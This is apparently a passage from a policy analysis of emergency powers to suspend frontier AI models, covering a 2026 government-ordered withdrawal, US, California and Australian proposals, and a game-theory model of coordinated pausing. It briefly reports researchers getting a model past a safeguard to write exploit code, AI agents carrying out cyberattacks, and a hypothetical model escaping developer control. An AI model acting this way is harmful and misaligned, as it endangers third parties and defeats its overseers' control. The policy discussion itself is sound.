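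One body doesn't need all seven powers. Thomas would let his self-regulatory organization order extra tests for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a repeat offender, while the government agency above it would handle suspensions and large fines. The industry's own experts would then make the frequent, minor decisions, and officials would make the rare, drastic ones.

### The Fable 5 suspension

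In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, although the government had no procedure for this. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls within days of their launch. According to TechCentral, a South African news site, he stretched rules written for physical goods to cover a cloud service.

Researchers at Amazon had got around one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they simply asked the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The model identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. The order forced Anthropic to disable both models worldwide overnight. It restored access two weeks later, after negotiating with the government. Thomas adds that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI, and that informal talks ended that restriction too.

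Anthropic complained that the negotiation had no rules or set procedure. It also disputed the danger by showing that less capable rival models could do the same thing. If Anthropic was right about the danger, the suspension inconvenienced its customers while protecting almost nobody. An oversight body with access to several companies' models could have resolved the dispute in days by running the same test on all of them.

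The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that the export-control order had become "a standing policy tool" that the government could use against any company it found inconvenient. Thomas thinks the government no longer believes that improvising works, and the Treasury's later interest in a FINRA-style regulator supports that view. Still, the government acted within days, faster than most of the bodies that followed rules later that year. The episode is a good reason to write the procedure in advance, but in a real emergency, a procedure that took three months would be worse than none.

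Under Hassabis's plan, Fable 5 would have been tested against a published protocol before launch, and flaws found later would have gone through a managed repair process. As TechCentral points out, the plan would have left the export-control powers in place.

### Four designs, none of them law

| Design | Strongest power | Trigger | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's federal agency | Blocking a model | The agency finds the model unsafe | Proposal |
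| California's report | Immediate shutdown | Imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing control | Recommendations to the Legislature |
| Australia's regulator | "Significant penalties" | Not yet defined | Government plan without a draft law |
| FRONTIER Act | Suspending development, deployment or internal use | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Bill in the US House, under revision |

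Dario Amodei argued in a June essay for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with statutory power to block unsafe models. The FAA approves each aircraft design before airlines can fly it, and can ground aircraft already in service. Of the bills in Congress, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to this, because it would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Strong powers don't guarantee a quick decision, however. When a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2019, the FAA grounded the aircraft only after China and the European Union had.

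California's SB 53 gives the state no power to stop a model. Governor Newsom vetoed a stronger bill in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). That bill would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" to shut a model down in an emergency. After the summer's incidents, he asked state agencies to reconsider these ideas, and in mid-November he released their report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond".

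Under the report's proposals, the state would set baseline standards, and licensed verification organizations would check that developers meet them throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relies on the Anadolu news agency, says the verifiers would give regulators their unredacted findings. Regulators would therefore see the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's public report.

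A shutdown order would take effect immediately, though the developer could challenge it and ask a court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and lift the order when the danger had passed. CalMatters describes the power as being for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system.

The report proposes cutting the deadline for reporting a critical incident to the state from 15 days to 48 hours. It would also widen the range of incidents that companies must report. SB 53 excludes many of the recent hacks because they caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophe.

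The most unusual proposal in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could cap the practice. A cap would let California act on a finding like METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup, even if no single model was dangerous yet. All of this needs legislation, and legislators could introduce bills from December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

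On November 10 the Australian government announced that it would legislate mandatory protections and propose a new regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties for frontier companies: maintaining security controls, managing serious risks, allowing independent evaluation, reporting incidents rapidly, publishing safety frameworks and adapting to new standards. The list does not include pausing or withdrawing a model, so the regulator would get mainly the weaker powers on the scale unless the bill adds more.

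The government hasn't said which companies the law would cover, what "rapidly" means or how large the penalties would be. It also hasn't decided whether regulators could use a company's own incident report against it. A parliamentary committee wants to restrict this, because companies will warn earlier if a warning can't be used to punish them. But too broad a restriction would let a negligent company protect itself by reporting promptly.

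Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, each of the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organization and give it unredacted records at any time. If the verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The bill would therefore settle whom an evaluator may call in an emergency, which METR's confidentiality agreements with Anthropic may leave open.

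The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding, would last 90 days, and could be renewed only with a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in federal court. This is a sensible way to handle uncertain evidence because the government could act quickly on a suspicion but would have to prove more to keep the restrictions in place.

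Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford to keep paying for some time. Willful violations would also be crimes, which is probably the stronger deterrent.

The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would discourage another case like Fable 5, although an administration could still restrict a model by citing a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

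Supporters and critics both think the bill would not let the government act early enough. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification and welcomed the bill, wants tools to make companies fix gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, observes that three of the four kinds of incident a developer must report require no harm, while the government can act only on large events. Commerce might hear within 72 hours that a model had escaped its developer's control but be unable to restrict it.

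The government would also need staff to use these powers. A new Commerce office would write the rules, license verifiers, read the incident reports and advise on emergency orders, but another LessWrong post argues that *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Existing agencies are ill-equipped to help. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reports that the Trump administration has cut a third of the staff at CISA, the cybersecurity agency that shares responsibility for the federal testing process.

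Trahan is now revising the bill. The July version would have barred states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, which would have blocked much of California's plan. A summary she released on November 19 would let stronger state laws survive. The new version would also require more incident reports and add audits of recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte hadn't signed on to the changes. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on November 29 that the full text was still unpublished, so the details of the emergency orders may change.

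Other bills would give the powers to other bodies. The SAFE AI Act would let the government's testing center limit how fast a company's capabilities grow, which Hashim and colleagues say could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for companies that disobey. Lawmakers introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test, with an unreleased model.

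In September, Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other safety bills. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

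### When one company's discovery should stop the others

A government that stops one developer may gain only a few months, because rivals are often that close behind. Under coordinated pausing, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, every developer would stop similar work when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. A law requiring the pause would avoid most of the antitrust problems that Felstead describes.

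A small example shows why companies may not pause without help. Companies A and B are both working on models with the same dangerous ability. If one continues while the other pauses, it takes $4 billion of business from the other. Each company that continues also creates a risk of disaster, with an expected cost of $3 billion to each of the two. In billions of dollars, the results are:

| | B pauses | B continues |
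|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −7, B: +1 |
| **A continues** | A: +1, B: −7 | A: −6, B: −6 |

A does better by continuing whatever B does. If B pauses, A gains $1 billion instead of nothing, and if B continues, A loses $6 billion instead of $7 billion. The same is true for B, so both continue and lose $6 billion each, although they would have lost nothing by pausing together.

Now suppose that both promise to pause, and that an inspector checks. If the inspector catches one company continuing, the other resumes. A company that cheats gains 1 if the inspector misses it and loses 6 if not. With a probability $v$ of being caught, cheating brings on average

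$$(1-v)\cdot 1 - v\cdot 6 = 1 - 7v,$$

which is a loss whenever $v$ is above about 14%. Even a mediocre inspector would be enough, and nobody would have to pay a fine. More generally, if $g$ is the business that a company gains by continuing alone and $h$ is the expected cost of disaster that each continuing company adds for both, the pause holds when

$$v > \frac{g-h}{g+h}.$$

If the companies estimate $h$ at only $1 billion, the inspector has to catch cheating 60% of the time. Companies that doubt the danger therefore need either much closer inspection or fines in addition to inspection.

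The numbers are invented, and real inspection would be uneven. A large training run uses so much computing power that an inspector with access to the data centers should notice it, but small experiments are easy to hide. The developers would also have to agree on what counts as similar work. A third company outside the agreement, for instance in China, could take customers from A and B while they paused, which makes pausing less attractive even if neither cheats.

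### Wrongful stops and missed dangers

Suppose that stopping a model for a few weeks costs its developer and customers $S$, and that the stop would prevent a disaster costing $D$, which has a probability $p$. On these figures alone, the stop is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{S}{D}.$$

If stopping a model costs $1 billion and the disaster would cost $20 billion, officials should act once the probability of disaster exceeds 5%. But if they stop 20 models that each carry a 5% risk, they can expect 19 of the stops to have been unnecessary. An agency could therefore make the right decision every time and still appear to have been wrong in nearly every case, and companies could cite those cases when they complain to Congress.

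Cheaper stops would help with both kinds of error. If officials could switch off only a model's hacking tools, at a cost of $200 million, they could act on a probability as low as 1%, and each false alarm would do less damage. This is the best reason for California's rule about the least restrictive measure and for FRONTIER's short provisional orders. The calculation leaves out deaths, which are a reason to act sooner, and the good a suspended model could have done, such as finding software flaws before criminals do.

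If a final FRONTIER order followed a provisional one, a developer could lose 135 days before the government had to make a new finding. If the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it would more than double in that time at companies that kept working. A false alarm could therefore leave the developer far behind its competitors. When the danger is real, their progress is another reason to pause similar work elsewhere.

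### Would the companies' own incentives be enough?

The Trump administration prefers voluntary safeguards. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves drugs.

Serious arguments support this view. A company whose model causes a disaster loses customers and faces lawsuits. In November, for example, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. A company's engineers also understand its model better than any official and can switch it off without a hearing. In 2026, developers themselves made every known decision that held back a leading American model, except for the Fable 5 order and the White House's similar pressure on OpenAI. An official with the power to stop models can also misuse it, and Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group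 CCIA, warns that overly restrictive rules could end up in court.

The two-company example shows when companies would stop without being told. If $h$ is larger than $g$, each company does better by pausing, whatever the other does. Anthropic's decision to delay training for six weeks while its rivals carried on suggests that a company may sometimes see its position this way. But $h$ includes only the harm a disaster would do to the companies, and most of the victims would be other people. Also, $g$ is largest when a company is about to take the lead, which is when its newest model is most likely to have an ability that nobody has seen before.

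Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, says standards bodies in finance worked because companies and countries that ignored them faced real penalties. Some of the pressure that advocates of self-restraint rely on already comes from governments, including the FTC's subpoenas and California's lawsuit, but both came after the agents had attacked someone.
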